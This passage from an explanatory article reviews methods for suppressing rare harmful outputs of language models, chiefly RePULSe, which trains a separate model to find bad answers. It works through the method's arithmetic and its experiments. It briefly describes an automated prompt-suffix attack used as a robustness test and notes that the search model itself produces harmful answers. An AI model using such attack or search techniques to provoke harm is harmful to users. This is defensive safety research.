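The algorithm first trains on every sampled answer, as in ordinary reward training. It then gradually discards the higher-scoring ones until it updates the model only on the lowest-scoring share of each batch, which is 20% to 40% in the settings that Chaudhary and colleagues compare. They tested the method on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with tasks such as completing a film review positively after a hostile opening. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The variety of its phrases barely changed, and its fluency fell slightly.

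These results concern difficult prompts rather than rare replies, because each batch mixes different prompts and its lowest-scoring answers come mostly from the hardest ones. The method's bad examples also have to come from the policy's own samples. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 128 has about a 1.3% chance of containing one. In the other batches, the worst fifth used for training consists of 26 answers without that failure.

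*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the risk level α an input to the model, so that a medical service could choose a more cautious setting than a story-writing app without retraining. It applies CVaR to the answers for each prompt separately, which is closer to the problem of rare replies. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each risk level. But the model still learns only from answers the policy happens to sample.

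### A second model that finds bad answers

Zhao and colleagues train a separate search model to supply the missing bad examples. Their method, RePULSe, repeats four steps:

1. Sample answers from the main model and update it with ordinary reward training.
2. Train the search model toward a target in which each answer's probability is proportional to π(y) · exp(−b · R(y)), where π is the main model and b sets how strongly the target favours low rewards.
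3. Sample answers from the search model and use importance weights to correct for its differences from the target.
4. Lower the main model's probability of those answers.

The search target is the formula for reward training with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose the main model gives a harmful answer with a reward of −5 once in 10,000 tries, and all its other answers have a reward of 5. At b = 1, the search target gives the harmful answer 69% of the time. An ordinary update lowers that answer's logit at a rate of 0.001, which is the answer's probability times the reward gap of 10. With a perfect search model and equal weight on both terms, the new term lowers the logit at a rate of about 0.69, nearly 700 times as fast.

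Once the harmful answer's probability has fallen to one in a million, the search target gives it a probability of only 2%. The new push is then about 2,000 times as strong as the ordinary one, but both shrink in proportion to the answer's probability. RePULSe therefore delays the stall seen in ordinary training but does not prevent it. A developer could raise b to 1.5, which would bring the harmful answer's probability under the search target back up to 77%.

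Zhao and colleagues train the search model with forward KL so that it will cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. If it found only insults, the main model would stop producing insults but might keep giving dangerous advice. Their case for forward KL rests on this argument, since their main experiments do not include a search model trained with reverse KL.

RePULSe, the method that beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the two-token experiment described earlier, also gave a better trade-off between reward and bad outputs when the researchers added a KL penalty.

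The researchers then ran tests in two larger settings, using 20,000 training prompts that mixed ordinary requests with ones designed to provoke bad replies. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose after reading examples.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
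| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| A reply counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| Test replies per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |

RePULSe needs two sets of samples for every update, which roughly doubles the computing time. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward (including the KL penalty) and the share of bad replies. In the smaller setting, the advantage appeared where bad replies were already rarest. The methods it beat included a version that looked for bad replies among the main model's own samples, so the separate search model seems to contribute.

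Another test measured resistance to an attack that automatically searches for text to add to a prompt. The attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 replies was bad. It generally succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe than against those trained with the other methods, but the test used only ten prompts.

These experiments don't show that RePULSe can remove one-in-a-million failures from a large model. The researchers could calculate exact probabilities only in the two-token experiment. In the larger setting, a trained model that gave no bad replies in 10,000 could still have a failure rate of up to three in 10,000.

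The method also depends on long training. With weaker KL penalties, where models took longer to converge, RePULSe did better than other methods trained for two passes through the data but much worse than those methods trained for four. RePULSe may be harder to use on a model that starts out fairly safe, because the search model then has few bad answers to learn from.

The search model is itself trained to produce harmful answers, so a highly capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or released it. It is also not trained to find harmful answers that the reward model scores highly, because the reward defines which answers count as bad.

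### Wide search and narrow answers

RePULSe suggests using one model to search for many kinds of failure and another to concentrate on acceptable answers. Broad coverage matters more for the search model, because training may leave in place any kind of failure it misses. If the answering model drops one of several correct proofs, the user can still get another.

The answering model can be "narrow" enough to avoid harm and still give a variety of proofs or viewpoints. In theory, the reverse-KL target already allows this if the reward scores harmful answers far below the rest and acceptable ones about equally. A developer could add a method such as MARA, which equalises the probabilities of good answers, or stance-distribution matching, which sets the mix of opinions. No experiment described here has combined any of these approaches with a search for harmful answers and then measured both the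 remaining variety and the rate of rare harm.

The search would also have to cover prompts. RePULSe looks for bad answers only to prompts that the developer supplies, and the rewording experiments by Angell and colleagues show that a fixed set of prompts can easily miss the dangerous wordings. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining RePULSe with existing techniques that find dangerous prompts. They have not tested RePULSe on long reasoning or on agents that use tools, where one answer may be a sequence of hundreds of actions.

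A developer who trains a model using one search model should test the result with a different one. In the earlier example, a model shows failure A in two of every 100,000 answers and failure B in eight, and the search model almost never produces B. Training against that search model could eliminate A and leave B unchanged. An estimate of the remaining risk made with the same search model would then almost certainly be close to zero, while the true rate would still be eight in 100,000.
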